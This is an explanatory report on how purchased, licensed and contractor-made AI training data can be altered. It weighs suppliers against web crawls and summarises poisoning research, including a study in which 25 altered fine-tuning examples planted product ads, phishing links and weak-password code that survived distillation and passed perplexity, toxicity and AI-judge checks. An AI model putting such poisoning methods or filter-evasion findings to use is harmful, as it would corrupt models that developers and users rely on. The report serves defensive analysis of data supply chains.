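# Integrity risks in purchased, licensed and contractor-supplied training data

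## How training data is bought and who can change it

Training data is the material an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns from: text, computer code, images, and records of human judgement about which answers are good. Companies that build large models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, gathered much of their early data from the open web, and they now also buy a great deal of data. News publishers sell them the right to train on old articles, brokers sell them the emails and code of companies that have closed, and specialist firms recruit people to write examples, grade answers and build practice tasks.

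Many people handle bought data before it reaches the developer, and some of them can change it. Data has integrity when it matches its seller's description and nobody has altered it without authority. Confidentiality means keeping the data secret. When Mercor, a large supplier of training data, confirmed a security breach in spring 2026, the immediate worry was confidentiality. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup* that outsiders may have copied company and user data. Copying a file does not alter it, but a worker with permission to open the file can break its integrity without leaking anything by secretly changing one answer.

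Ordinary security tools are better at preventing training data from being copied than from being swapped. In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, an issue brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Sherman (2025) judged that access controls and encryption are the wrong remedy for data poisoning. Data poisoning means deliberately altering or adding training data so that a model learns something its developer did not intend. Access controls and encryption keep out people who lack permission, but someone whose job is to write the data already has permission.

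### The stages of training

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine what it does. Training sets the weights in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns grammar, facts and styles by learning to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. Post-training then uses far less data to shape how the model behaves.

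Post-training has several parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on worked examples of good answers. Preference data records which of two or more answers a rater judged better, and the developer uses it to push the model towards the kind of answer raters favour. In a training environment, the model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to a high score. This learning by trial and reward is called reinforcement learning.

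AI training has been shifting towards post-training. A head of product at Scale AI, one of the big data suppliers, said that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months before (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, a November 2026 article on the trade in training environments, credits post-training with the whole gain between releases that share a base model, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

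### Four ways to buy

A licensed archive is content that a publisher or platform (the licensor) already holds and lets a developer train on for a fee. Meta pays News Corp, owner of the Wall Street Journal, up to $50 million a year under a contract of at least three years, according to The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-year AI deal with News Corp*. Meta may use current articles in its AI products and train on the archives. OpenAI's agreement with News Corp is worth more than $250 million over five years. The magazine publisher Condé Nast has also signed a multi-year agreement with Meta, as Davies (2026) reported on 30 November in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*.

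Not every licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company supplies training data. Most of the 2025 agreements in Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies* allow training, but the Washington Post's announcement with OpenAI mentions only the display of summaries, quotations and links. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 licensing deals, thinks training is becoming a less common part of them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). When a licence does cover training, the publisher's archive mostly suits pretraining, which needs large amounts of finished prose, but the reported terms seldom specify a training stage.

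A data broker acquires datasets from others and resells them. Much of the recent trade is in ordinary companies' internal records, such as chat threads, emails, documents and source code. SimpleClosure, a firm that winds up failed start-ups, removes personal details from these records and licenses the rest. Jacobs's *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups* reports that it made nearly 100 sales in a year, at $10,000 to $100,000 per company. A few months later its platform had handled more than 150, according to VirasoroVirtual's *Las startups que cierran venden sus datos a laboratorios de IA* (2026). Small's *Don't Delete Your Old Slack* (2026) reports that Micro1, which brokers records from larger firms, pays from a couple of hundred thousand dollars to a few million, and that its chief executive says about 200 businesses a day sign up to explore a sale.

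Bankruptcy courts sell such records too. Spirit Airlines, a US carrier, collapsed in May 2026. In August, Google won the auction for its data with a bid of $10 million, against Mercor's $7.5 million. ITPro's *Google just spent $10 million in an auction for Spirit Airlines data* lists 100 million emails, 500 million chat messages and 30 million lines of code. On 11 November the sale still needed the bankruptcy judge's approval, according to Novaknown's *Spirit Email Messages Auctioned to Google for AI Training* (2026).

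Company records could be used in pretraining like any other text, but buyers seem to value them more for post-training. Surge AI, another supplier, buys them to build simulated workplaces where its customers' models practise tasks. It is unclear how much more a model improves with real records than with invented ones, and VirasoroVirtual notes that no company has yet published a comparison.

The third kind of purchase is labelling and rating. A vendor is a company that labels, writes or generates data to order. Contractors do the work, usually remotely and not as the vendor's employees. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, described contractors who read real conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and rate and criticise its answers, checking among other things that it does not flatter the user. Developers use this feedback in post-training,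 as preference data or written corrections.

Vendors also make data to order. A lawyer or a doctor may write example answers for supervised fine-tuning, or another AI model may generate the examples, which are then called synthetic data. Most vendors combine the two methods. Snorkel AI's chief executive told Reuters that human experts devise the company's scenarios, tasks and grading rules, while specialised models do much of the laborious checking (CNA, *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*).

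Training environments are the most elaborate product of this kind. In ChinaTalk's example, a developer wants a model that makes better slides. The vendor builds a working copy of PowerPoint and hires consultants or designers to write a rubric, the list of points on which the grader scores each attempt. For coding tasks, vendors buy companies' code repositories, including old bugs and the engineers' repairs. The developer gives the model the code from before a repair and tests whether the model finds the fix. Brokered records can therefore end up inside a made-to-order product, two sales away from the people who wrote them. The author of a rubric also has more influence than someone who rates a single comparison, because the rubric affects every attempt the model makes at the task.

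Some datasets and environments are sold to more than one customer. Scale AI, for example, licenses ready-made ones through its *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data* catalogue. ChinaTalk reported that Chinese labs buy the same products as American labs because they know they are good, and that an American lab may pay four or five times the usual price for exclusivity. An alteration in a resold product would reach every customer who trained on it.

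### The size of the trade

Vendor revenue is the best measure of how much work passes through contractors. The figures for Mercor come from Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, which repeats Bloomberg's reporting. Those for Handshake and Micro1 come from Inc. Russia, which repeats TechCrunch's.

| Vendor | Annualised revenue in 2026 | Earlier level | Source |
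|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $2 billion (summer) | $1 billion four months before | Outlook Business |
| Handshake | over $1 billion (earlier in the year) | not given | Inc. Russia |
| Micro1 | $500 million (August) | $100 million eight months before | Inc. Russia |
| Snorkel AI | over $350 million (September) | about $20 million a year before | CNA |

The figures for Mercor, Handshake and Micro1 are gross, and most of the money goes to contractors. Mercor's contractors receive 60 to 70 per cent of what its customers pay, or more than $4 million a day. Mercor pays them more in a fortnight than Meta pays News Corp in a year. About 91 per cent of Mercor's $614 million revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build large general-purpose models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. ChinaTalk estimates that American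 vendors sell Chinese labs roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data.

Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, announced in November that investors had put in $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) wrote of more than five million experts in the company's network "getting paid" to train models. The summer's payments would come to about 80 cents a day for each of them, so the number presumably counts everyone who has signed up. An internal document that Cox obtained gives a firmer figure of more than ten thousand contractors on some OpenAI projects. Mercor has about 400 full-time staff. If a vendor of that size put every employee on one such project, each would supervise about 25 contractors.

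### One rating task, from instructions to training set

Suppose a developer wants its model to answer questions about tenancy law more helpfully, so it orders several thousand comparisons between pairs of answers. Cox's sources describe the contractors and reviewers who would handle these comparisons. Less is public about the steps before and after, so outsiders have to infer them from what a rating tool and a training run require.

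The developer's staff choose the questions and the pairs of answers, and write the instructions that define what makes one answer better than another. At this point only the developer can change the data, and its document history shows who changed what. A mistake in the instructions is still serious, because every rater will follow it. The vendor's project managers then load the material into a rating tool, recruit raters, and usually shorten the instructions. They can change the questions, the guidance and, if they have an administrator's account, any answer the raters later give. The tool normally logs these changes, but the vendor keeps the log.

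The vendor may subcontract part of the job, perhaps to a staffing firm in another country. That firm decides who gets an account, and if it lets workers share accounts, the log no longer reliably shows who did the work. The only remaining records are a contract and a payroll, and the buyer may not see either.

Next a contractor opens the task, reads two answers about a withheld deposit, picks one and types a reason. The tool records the account name, the choice, the comment and the time taken. OpenAI's vendors evidently record timing too, since reviewers there treat very fast work as a warning sign. Contractors can normally enter or change data only in the tasks assigned to them.

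The reviewer is often another contractor. Reviewers approve a rating, send it back or, in some tools, correct it themselves, so one reviewer can affect the work of many raters. Some tools keep every version of a rating, while others overwrite the original and record only the approval.

Somebody at the vendor then exports the finished ratings to a delivery file, with one line per comparison. For a short time, that person or the export script can change every line at once. The file usually contains less information than the rating tool did. It must include the question, the two answers and the choice, but it may identify the rater only by a code number or not at all. If the parties agreed on it, the vendor also sends a checksum, a short value computed from the file that changes when any part of the file changes. A matching checksum shows that nobody altered the file after the vendor computed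 the value, but it can't reveal earlier changes.

Finally, the buyer's engineers remove duplicates, filter out bad entries and merge the delivery with those of other vendors. They have write access to all of the data, and the buyer's systems record the versions. Unless the engineers label each entry with its vendor and batch, nobody can later trace strange behavior in the model to a particular delivery, let alone to an individual rater.

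### The path of an archive

An article in a licensed archive goes through fewer steps than a rating, but over a longer period. A reporter writes it, an editor changes it, and years later anyone with the right account on the publisher's system can still correct it or add a paragraph. The system normally keeps a byline, a date and some history of revisions. The publisher exports the archive or opens a connection for the buyer to collect it, and whoever runs the export has access to every article. The delivered copy often contains only the latest version of each article, so a reader could not distinguish a correction made in 2015 from a sentence inserted last week. The buyer's engineers then clean and merge the copy, as they do with ratings.

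When a company's records are sold as training data, the firm that removes personal details can also change them. *Spirit Airlines data* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google designates and pays for that firm in the Spirit sale. The scrubbing must preserve referential integrity, meaning that if a code replaces an employee's name, the same code must stand for that employee everywhere so that the records can still be linked. This work is legitimate, but it gives one firm the authority to rewrite hundreds of millions of messages. Google receives only the scrubbed version, so it cannot compare it with the original. If the company that produced the records has closed, there may also be nobody left to ask about them. SimpleClosure advises founders to sell early, saying that assets are worth the most while the team can still answer questions.

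### Error, fraud and tampering

Delivered data can be wrong without an attacker, through error or fraud. An error is a fault that nobody intended. ChinaTalk mentions buggy copies of applications and rubrics that rewarded incorrect behaviour. Fraud means delivering something other than the work the buyer paid for in order to collect the payment, with no aim of changing the model. For example, contractors lost their places on OpenAI projects for passing off a chatbot's output as their own judgement.

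Tampering is poisoning by a supplier, who alters the data to change the model. Cox spoke to one contractor, with experience at several AI companies, who sometimes picked the worst answer to sabotage the training. This is a single anonymous account, and the contractor doubted that the sabotage made much difference, since hundreds of others were also rating answers.

The same contractor also admitted to sometimes paying no attention and choosing at random. In the delivery file, mistaken, random and malicious choices look identical, because each is a line with answer B marked as better. Differences show only over many lines. A rater who chooses at random will still agree with careful colleagues about half the time, while one who always picks the worse answer will hardly ever agree with them. A rater who works honestly except on one subject would be harder to notice than either.

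### Three views of the risk

People who accept all of this can still disagree about how much it matters. Some think buying from known suppliers under contract is about the safest way to obtain data, because a publisher or vendor is identifiable and has a reputation and a business to lose, unlike whoever wrote a random web page. Others think a vendor's thousands of contractors, whom the buyer has never met, give a rival, a criminal group or a state an inexpensive way to tamper with a model. A third group thinks saboteurs are rare and that most of the effort should go to fraud and careless work, which occur every day and do more harm.

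The disagreement depends on several factual questions. Does a seller control what is in the data it sells? Has anyone other than one discontented rater tampered with purchased data to real effect? How much altered data does it take to change a model when the rest is sound? Would the buyer notice the changes in the data or in the trained model? How much can a contract, certificate or audit establish about work the buyer never observed?

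## The case for known suppliers under contract

The argument that bought data is safer than crawled data, meaning text collected automatically from websites, rests on four advantages. A developer that buys data knows who supplied it, can limit who may change it, can claim compensation if it is bad, and can keep the delivered files to recheck later. Anyone can write on the open web, and a developer that trains on its pages seldom knows who wrote them or who has changed them since.

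### What a contract changes

Crawled data is most vulnerable to tampering when a dataset is only a list of web addresses, because the curator does not control what is at those addresses. Each developer downloads the pages or images itself, perhaps years after the list was published. By then some of the site names will have expired, and whoever buys one decides what developers receive from it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued that May with American, British and New Zealand agencies, put the price of enough expired sites to poison such a dataset at about $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. People who compile data from Wikipedia do not control its content either. Wikipedia publishes copies of itself on a known schedule, so an attacker can edit pages just beforehand, and the copy will keep the edits even if volunteers undo them an hour later. The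 guidance cites an estimate that an attacker could poison up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia this way.

A publisher that licenses its own archive seems to control it, because the articles sit on the publisher's systems and only people with accounts there can change them. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) concludes that a dataset by unknown creators, by contrast, may be good enough for teaching a model ordinary language but is unsuitable for specialised terms or critical tasks. Developers buy much of their data for these specialised and critical uses.

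Sellers also have something to lose if they supply bad data. News Corp could lose its fees from Meta, and Mercor could lose the AI developers who provide most of its revenue. A contract can add refunds or damages. Readers may alert publishers to problems by complaining about a strange paragraph in an article. But nobody reads a file of ratings that way, and readers would never see a change made only to the exported copy of an archive.

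Finally, a purchase gives the buyer a fixed set of files on a known date. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's May guidance recommends that developers digitally sign incoming data and store it in a database that accepts additions but prevents undetected edits. If the database fails its check before a training run, the developer should stop and investigate. Suppose a buyer stores an archive of legal articles this way, and two years later researchers discover a new kind of poisoning. The buyer can scan the same files for it, trace a suspicious paragraph to one article, and ask the publisher who edited that article and when.

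A developer can store a crawl too. Common Crawl, a non-profit, has kept copies of web pages for 18 years and lets anyone use them. The advantage of buying data is therefore that the developer can ask the seller about it, and how much this helps depends on the seller's records.

### Checking the supplier

A buyer can know a seller's name and little else about the seller. Sherman's brief for the Atlantic Council is the fullest account of what else to find out, though it does not claim that bought data is safer than crawled data. He argues that most risks to AI data are familiar risks to any data, so developers should match them to existing security practices before inventing new ones. He describes three ways to do this.

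A buyer can choose security measures according to whether data is in storage, moving between systems or in use. The US standards agency NIST publishes measures for each state. Stored data, for example, needs encryption and perhaps an offline copy, while data in transit needs protection against interception and alteration. For a delivery of ratings, the buyer would apply these measures in turn to the vendor's export file, the transfer and its own copy.

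Another way is to start with the attacker and consider what they want, what they can do, which weaknesses they could exploit, and how bad the result would be. Sherman imagines a start-up that fears a military hacker will steal its model's weights. The start-up has secured its own accounts well, but its many vendors and contractors offer other ways in. His example concerns theft, but someone who wanted to alter training data could use the same entry points.

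For purchased data, the most important approach is to examine the supplier. Sherman warns that a supplier may poison data deliberately, or have security so poor that others can. His remedy, "Know Your Supplier", borrows from the checks that banks and exporters make on their customers. The buyer finds out who owns the supplier, which country it is registered in and whether a foreign government could influence it, then checks its security and that of its own suppliers. Sherman suggests standard security terms in every contract, a trial period for new suppliers and a quarterly review of each one. Buyers could also require suppliers to state what they do against poisoning, such as filtering their data.

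Sherman does not think a supplier's good reputation is enough. If a university's website offers a dataset, he wants the developer to ask whether the university made it or only hosts it for others, and whether those others can upload whatever they like. The same questions apply to data brokers.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) gave similar advice in October, this time with agencies from seven other countries. They ask organisations to identify their suppliers and subcontractors, examine their track records, and put security requirements into contracts, possibly including a right to audit. Suppliers should report incidents when they discover them, and buyers should hold outside data on isolated systems and test it before moving it to their own. The agencies call avoiding unknown sources a simple but effective way to reduce the risk of poisoned data, and say that prevention often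 works better than detection for data risks. This is about the closest any official document comes to endorsing known suppliers. The agencies give no figures on how often bought and crawled data are poisoned, so their advice rests on a judgement about access and incentives.

### What Sherman concedes

Sherman judges that encryption and access controls do not address poisoning, which limits his own advice, because two of his three approaches rely heavily on them. His example is web data. A developer that protects its files perfectly after collecting them will catch any later change, but if someone poisoned a page before collection, the developer will preserve the poisoned data. Purchased data has the same gap, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre acknowledges in its October guidance that checksums do not close it.

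Sherman therefore looks to filters that search the data for poison, tests of the finished model, and checks on suppliers. He admits that checking suppliers will be difficult because many are opaque, and he compares them to software vendors, which may not want to give customers a full list of the contractors and other firms they depend on. He still thinks audits and continuous monitoring can reduce the risk. That seems reasonable for a vendor's general security, but it is less clear how an auditor would learn that the owner of a properly managed account was rating dishonestly.

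### Poisoning the web and poisoning from inside

The most useful argument for private data is that it is harder for attackers to reach than public web text. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compares two attackers. The first plants text on public websites in the hope that it enters a model's pretraining data. This attacker needs no access to the AI company but cannot control whether the text survives filtering, whether the developer selects it, or whether it influences the model as intended. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach "spray and pray". The second attacker wants to alter post-training data, most of which comes from private sources, and so needs insider access.

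In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely an attacker is to get text into training data by commenting on other people's web pages. In a sample of about 180,000 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4 per cent had comments. The researchers replaced existing comments in stored copies of the pages with planted ones, then ran the pages through the software that prepared Dolma 3, a public pretraining dataset. About 72 per cent of the planted comments survived the step that extracts plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those survived the filters. Multiplied together, these figures give a 0.13 per cent chance that an attempt on a random page would end up in the training data. Poisoned advertisements had no chance, because this kind of crawler saves the page before the advertisement loads.

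A 0.13 per cent chance is low, but it gives a developer little protection. An earlier experiment by other researchers needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. At Graf and colleagues' rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get that many through, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. An attacker could try far fewer by skipping pages without comments, since about 4 per cent of the comments planted on suitable pages got through. The filters assess the quality of whole pages and did little to single out malicious comments. They let through 7.2 per cent of ordinary comments, not much more than the share of planted ones. Large AI companies use their own crawlers and filters, so their figures may be higher or lower.

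The web attacker is also at a disadvantage because more training follows. Graf and colleagues also trained small models on text in which a few planted passages praised one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When the planted passages made up 0.1 per cent of the training text, the largest of these models favoured the praised company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After fine-tuning on clean examples, the gap was under 3 points. These models were far smaller than commercial ones, and bias is only one kind of poisoning. Still, the result suggests that sound post-training data can undo some of the damage from the web, which is a reason to buy that data from a reliable supplier. It also gives reason to worry about tampering with post-training data, because less training follows to weaken the effect.

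Banerjee and Aarne see risks in private data too. They argue that an insider may succeed more often than a web attacker, because an insider can study the developer's filters and write poisoned data to pass them. They also think post-training data probably gets less rigorous vetting than pretraining data, since AI companies know that people try to poison the web but may underestimate the risk from insiders. The companies do not publish how they vet either kind of data, so this is an informed suspicion.

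Insiders have different levels of access. An engineer at the AI company may be able to see both the data and the filters. A vendor's contractor can write data that is meant for the developer, and does not have to rely on a crawler picking it up, as a web attacker does. But the contractor normally cannot see how the developer will filter the data. A contractor is therefore better placed than a web attacker but not as well placed as an engineer.

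An attacker can corrupt some post-training data without an insider. Banerjee and Aarne note that developers may train a chatbot on ordinary users' ratings of its answers, so an attacker could provoke bad answers and then rate them highly. They recommend heightened scrutiny of data from outside companies such as Scale AI, and say researchers still need to work out how a data provider could prove to a buyer that its data is intact. On their account, private data is harder for attackers to reach than the web, but a buyer should not rely on a supplier's assurances.

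### What the case assumes

The case depends on sellers controlling what they sell. The $60 attack works because a dataset's curator doesn't control the pages the dataset lists. A publisher has more control over its archive, but any text in it from outside contributors or readers has the same weakness as the web. A broker sells records that other people wrote, on systems the broker never ran.

The case for known suppliers also depends on insider access being hard to get. A newspaper hires its editors one at a time and usually meets them, but vendors recruit contractors remotely and by the thousand, so an attacker might gain access by applying for a job.

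Above all, these deterrents depend on someone discovering the breach. Suppose a vendor would lose $10 million under its contract for delivering altered data. If the buyer were certain to find the alteration, the vendor could justify spending up to $10 million to prevent it. If the buyer would find it only one time in a hundred, the expected penalty falls to $100,000, which might be less than the cost of checking the contractors' work properly. The expected cost of refunds, damages and lost business falls in the same way. The contractor who made the change has even less to fear, because the contract binds the vendor and the delivery file may not identify the contractor.

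## The case that vendors' contractors are a way to tamper with models

As Banerjee and Aarne argued, attackers can't reach most post-training data without insider access, but vendors give a limited form of that access to thousands of remote workers whom the developer has not vetted. Getting hired by a vendor, or bribing one of its workers, may be much easier than breaking into the developer's own systems.

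Hershkovitz's *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, includes insiders among the likely attackers and labelling among the stages they could attack. Hershkovitz thinks poisoning often takes less effort than a conventional cyber operation, since an attacker may only have to put altered material where a developer will train on it. But none of the four cases in the memorandum's summary involves a data vendor. The argument about contractors therefore depends on how easily an attacker could become one, and on how much damage a contractor could do with a normal share of the work.

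### Getting hired

Mercor's hiring process is quick and largely automated. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, follows an out-of-work content marketer given the pseudonym Katya. An AI interviewer called Melvin asked about her CV, and Mercor emailed her an offer a few weeks later. She had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software. She then joined several hundred people who were writing questions for a chatbot, along with ideal answers and lists of what made each answer good. Mercor cancelled that project within days. Its next offer came on a Sunday evening, and the training call was 45 minutes after she signed.

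The background check and the monitoring software are obstacles to tampering, but they are better at catching other problems. A background check can expose a false name or a criminal record, but it won't identify someone with a clean record who intends harm or is paid to cause it after starting work. Monitoring software can show a contractor pasting in a chatbot's output, but it records the same activity whether the contractor types a biased answer or a fair one.

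Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that Mercor also says it accepts only 1 to 2 per cent of applicants, and describes people on Reddit asking one another how to get past the AI interviewer. That rate would probably keep out a single average candidate, but an attacker who could send a hundred would expect to place one or two.

Other vendors have checked less. A former manager at Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by Scale AI, told Inc. magazine that there were "no background checks whatsoever" and that nobody verified whether workers had the degrees customers asked for, as Futurism reported. The manager recalled receiving 800 spammers in one batch and having too few staff to track them down. Supervision can also weaken during a project. On one project that Bianet describes, the customer sharply cut the time allowed for each task while the workforce tripled.

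A developer that buys from many vendors is exposed to the least careful of them. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) cites research by SOMO, a Dutch non-profit, which found at least 30 data-work platforms serving Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Some of the secrecy Dias objects to would hinder an attacker. Platforms often don't tell workers who the customer is, and the managers of one worker, Katya, referred only to "the client". Someone who wanted to alter Google's models might spend a month working on Meta's, or join a project that closed two days later, as Katya's first one did.

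The secrecy is imperfect. Cox's contractors knew that they were working for OpenAI. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider opened 85 Scale AI documents, totaling thousands of pages, because anyone with the link could read them. They contained instructions, training data and other project material for named customers, and anyone with the link could also edit some of them. If one of the editable files held instructions for raters, an outsider could have changed the work of everyone on the project without being hired.

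### Accounts for sale

Some people do this work without passing any check, by using somebody else's account. *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch, found a black market in accounts on Outlier, the platform through which Scale AI recruits better-paid contractors. Outlier pays more in rich countries, so a worker in Kenya can earn more by using a Canadian's account than by opening one at home.

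An AlgorithmWatch reporter posed as a Spanish resident and met a man with a Kenyan phone number, "Felix", who offered to open an Outlier account in the reporter's name. Felix connected through a service that made his internet traffic appear to come from a home in Spain. The reporter stopped the process when Outlier asked for photo identification, which a real resident could have supplied. Felix claimed to obtain ten such accounts a day. Some offers in this market are scams. One seller took $100 from the reporters, asked for $50 more and never handed over the account.

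Renting may be more common than buying. A Kenyan worker called Victor showed the reporters a Canadian account he had used the week before, and said its owner let him keep half the pay. He said the quality of the work mattered most, because bad work gets accounts suspended. Business Insider separately found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts, according to Briefly's *AI training is booming*. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the journalists reported them.

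These arrangements undo any vetting the vendor has done, because the vendor checked the Canadian but Victor writes the data. The owner has also accepted money to let a stranger produce training data, perhaps without knowing what the stranger writes. Someone bribing an honest contractor would have to get them to agree to much more than that.

Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must verify their identity and that it watches for fraud in real time. These measures evidently work to some extent. One man who said he ran a team of Kenyan workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and that he couldn't work out why. But stricter identity checks also bring legal trouble. The privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under European data protection law in October 2026, partly over Outlier's biometric checks, according to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *On 27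 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*.

AlgorithmWatch reports no cases of altered data. The people it met wanted wages, and Victor's remark suggests they have a reason to do the work properly, but an attacker could use the same market.

### Workers under false names

North Korea, which is under heavy international sanctions, earns money by getting its citizens remote jobs abroad under false names. Help Net Security's *Elite members of North Korean society fake their way into Western paychecks* (2026) summarises research on the scheme by IBM's X-Force security group and the firm Flare. The workers invent names and careers, edit photographs, and build profiles on LinkedIn and the freelance site Upwork. They work on remote computers that appear to be in the right country. The scheme earns about $500 million a year, and some workers also steal information or extort their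 employers.

Amazon has blocked at least 1,800 North Korean applicants since April 2024, as the Financial Times reported and Digi24's *„Mini-armata” de angajați falși a lui Kim Jong Un a invadat Europa* repeated in Romanian. Amazon's head of security said these applicants increasingly apply for AI and machine learning jobs. Some now pay real people to attend video interviews for them.

Neither article names a data vendor, so the link to training data is an inference. The inference is reasonable because data vendors also recruit remotely, through the kinds of online profile and video interview that these workers have learned to fake. The workers mainly want to collect pay, and they often do the job well. An adviser at Google's threat intelligence group recalled telling a client that one of its workers was a North Korean agent. The client asked whether the adviser was certain, since the man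 was among its best employees. A state that wanted to alter a model could use the same workers and false identities, but it would have to give them different orders.

### Twenty-five altered examples

*Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025), a study from Northeastern University and Google DeepMind, tested an attacker who controls some of the contractors writing example answers for supervised fine-tuning. The attacker can add altered examples once, but cannot change any other part of the training and does not know what kind of model the developer is building.

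Chaudhari and colleagues argue that this is realistic because thousands of people write such examples remotely with little supervision, and nobody can read every contribution closely. They suggest that an attacker could bribe contractors to take part, but give no example of this happening. Labour research cited by Vermes, in *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People*, found that about 86 per cent of data workers struggled to pay their bills last year. Such hardship makes a bribe more tempting, but it is not evidence that anyone has offered one.

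The researchers started with Gemma2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion weights that could already follow instructions. They trained it further on 10,000 examples, 500 for each of 20 kinds of task. They then used it as a "teacher" and trained a smaller "student" model to imitate its answers. The student was Gemma2-2B, which has 2 billion weights. This process is called distillation, and developers often use it to make cheap models.

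In the main test, 25 of the 10,000 examples, or 0.25 per cent, were altered summaries of product reviews that also promoted Gibble, an invented company. After training, the teacher promoted Gibble in 69.4 per cent of its product-review summaries, and the student did so in 76.9 per cent. Neither model mentioned Gibble in any other kind of task, including closely related ones such as summarising film reviews.

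The researchers tried five other biases, mostly with a 7-billion-weight student model from a different family, Alibaba's Qwen. Without the altered examples, the models showed these biases in at most 0.3 per cent of answers.

| Bias planted in the examples | Teacher's biased answers | Student's biased answers |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements for Gibble in review summaries | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| A phishing link, which could lead to a fraudulent site | 82.8% | 92.2% |
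| Children's poems set in the United States | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Meat dishes suggested in summaries of recipe reviews | 46.8% | 72.4% |
| Password software that generates guessable passwords | 75.8% | 88.5% |
| Code that relies on an unverified software library | 58.0% | 77.0% |

The gap between 69.4 and 76.9 per cent is smaller than the spread across the three runs, so by itself it is weak evidence that distillation strengthens a bias. But the student was more biased than its teacher in every pairing of models that the researchers tried. The gap was larger when the attacker altered 50 examples across many kinds of task. The teacher promoted Gibble in 5.6 per cent of answers on unfamiliar tasks, and the student in 33.4 per cent. A developer that checked only the teacher could miss most of the problem in the student model it sold.

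### Bias that passes for taste

Chaudhari and colleagues then ran checks that a buyer might use on a vendor's delivery. One measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, since garbled or unnatural writing scores high. The altered answers averaged 7.8 and the honest ones 14.1, so a filter that rejected high scores would have been more likely to remove honest answers than altered ones. Three tools that look for hateful or demeaning language also flagged nothing, because an advertisement for a shopping site contains no such language.

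The most relevant check used another AI model, Qwen2-32B, to score each example from 1 to 10 for any kind of bias. The altered examples got low scores, no different from those of honest examples. Tests of the finished models also did not detect the change, because the altered models did about as well as clean ones on school and university exam questions.

Human reviewers might have done better, but the researchers did not use any. In one summary, a customer complains that a glass was so thin it cut their feet, and the model recommends Gibble Shopping. A careful reviewer could reject that, because nobody asked for a recommendation. Bias in the poems is harder to spot, because there is nothing wrong with a children's poem set in Hawaii, and the bias shows only when one contractor's poems are all set in America. If challenged about one poem, the contractor could call it a creative choice. Chaudhari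 and colleagues call this "plausible deniability", and it applies to most work that vendors sell, since developers hire people to write and judge answers where no automatic test can tell good from bad.

They propose a set of rules for each kind of task. A rule that review summaries must not recommend other products would catch the Gibble examples, and an automatic rater could send violations to a person. They did not test this. A buyer would also have to think of the right rule before knowing what the attacker wanted, and few people would think of a rule against Hawaii, for example.

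### One contractor's share

If 400 contractors, about as many as worked on Katya's first project, split the 10,000 examples equally, each would write 25. One contractor could therefore write all the altered examples in the main test as a normal share of the work. Katya's tasks took several hours each. At three hours each, 25 tasks would take 75 hours, or about two weeks of full-time work. At $45 an hour, the starting rate in the advertisement that first led her to Mercor, the vendor would pay the attacker about $3,400.

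The calculation assumes that one contractor can choose what to write about, because all 25 altered examples concerned product reviews. If the vendor assigned the 20 kinds of task at random, each contractor would receive about one of each, and the attacker would need some 20 contractors to collect 25 reviews. This problem doesn't arise if the vendor hires specialists or lets contractors invent their own questions as Katya did. The attack on many kinds of task doesn't depend on contractors choosing their topics, but it uses 50 examples, as many as two contractors would write.

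The researchers kept the teacher's 20 kinds of task separate from the student's, which included product reviews. The 25 altered summaries were therefore apparently the only product-review summaries in the teacher's fine-tuning data. They made up 0.25 per cent of the whole set, but probably close to 100 per cent of its product-review summaries. At a real vendor, other contractors would probably be writing honest examples of the same kind, and the model would learn from both. An attacker could get near the experiment's conditions only on a narrow subject that few other contractors cover, such as one branch of tax law.

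Chaudhari and colleagues also stopped after fine-tuning. Commercial developers usually then train on preference data and for safety, and Graf and colleagues found that later clean training removed most of the bias they had planted. Chaudhari and colleagues cite experiments in which other implanted behaviours survived safety training, but they did not test whether theirs would. Their largest altered model had 14 billion weights, far fewer than the biggest commercial models. No real vendor or contractor took part, so the study measures what altered examples do once they are in the training set, but not how many would reach it.

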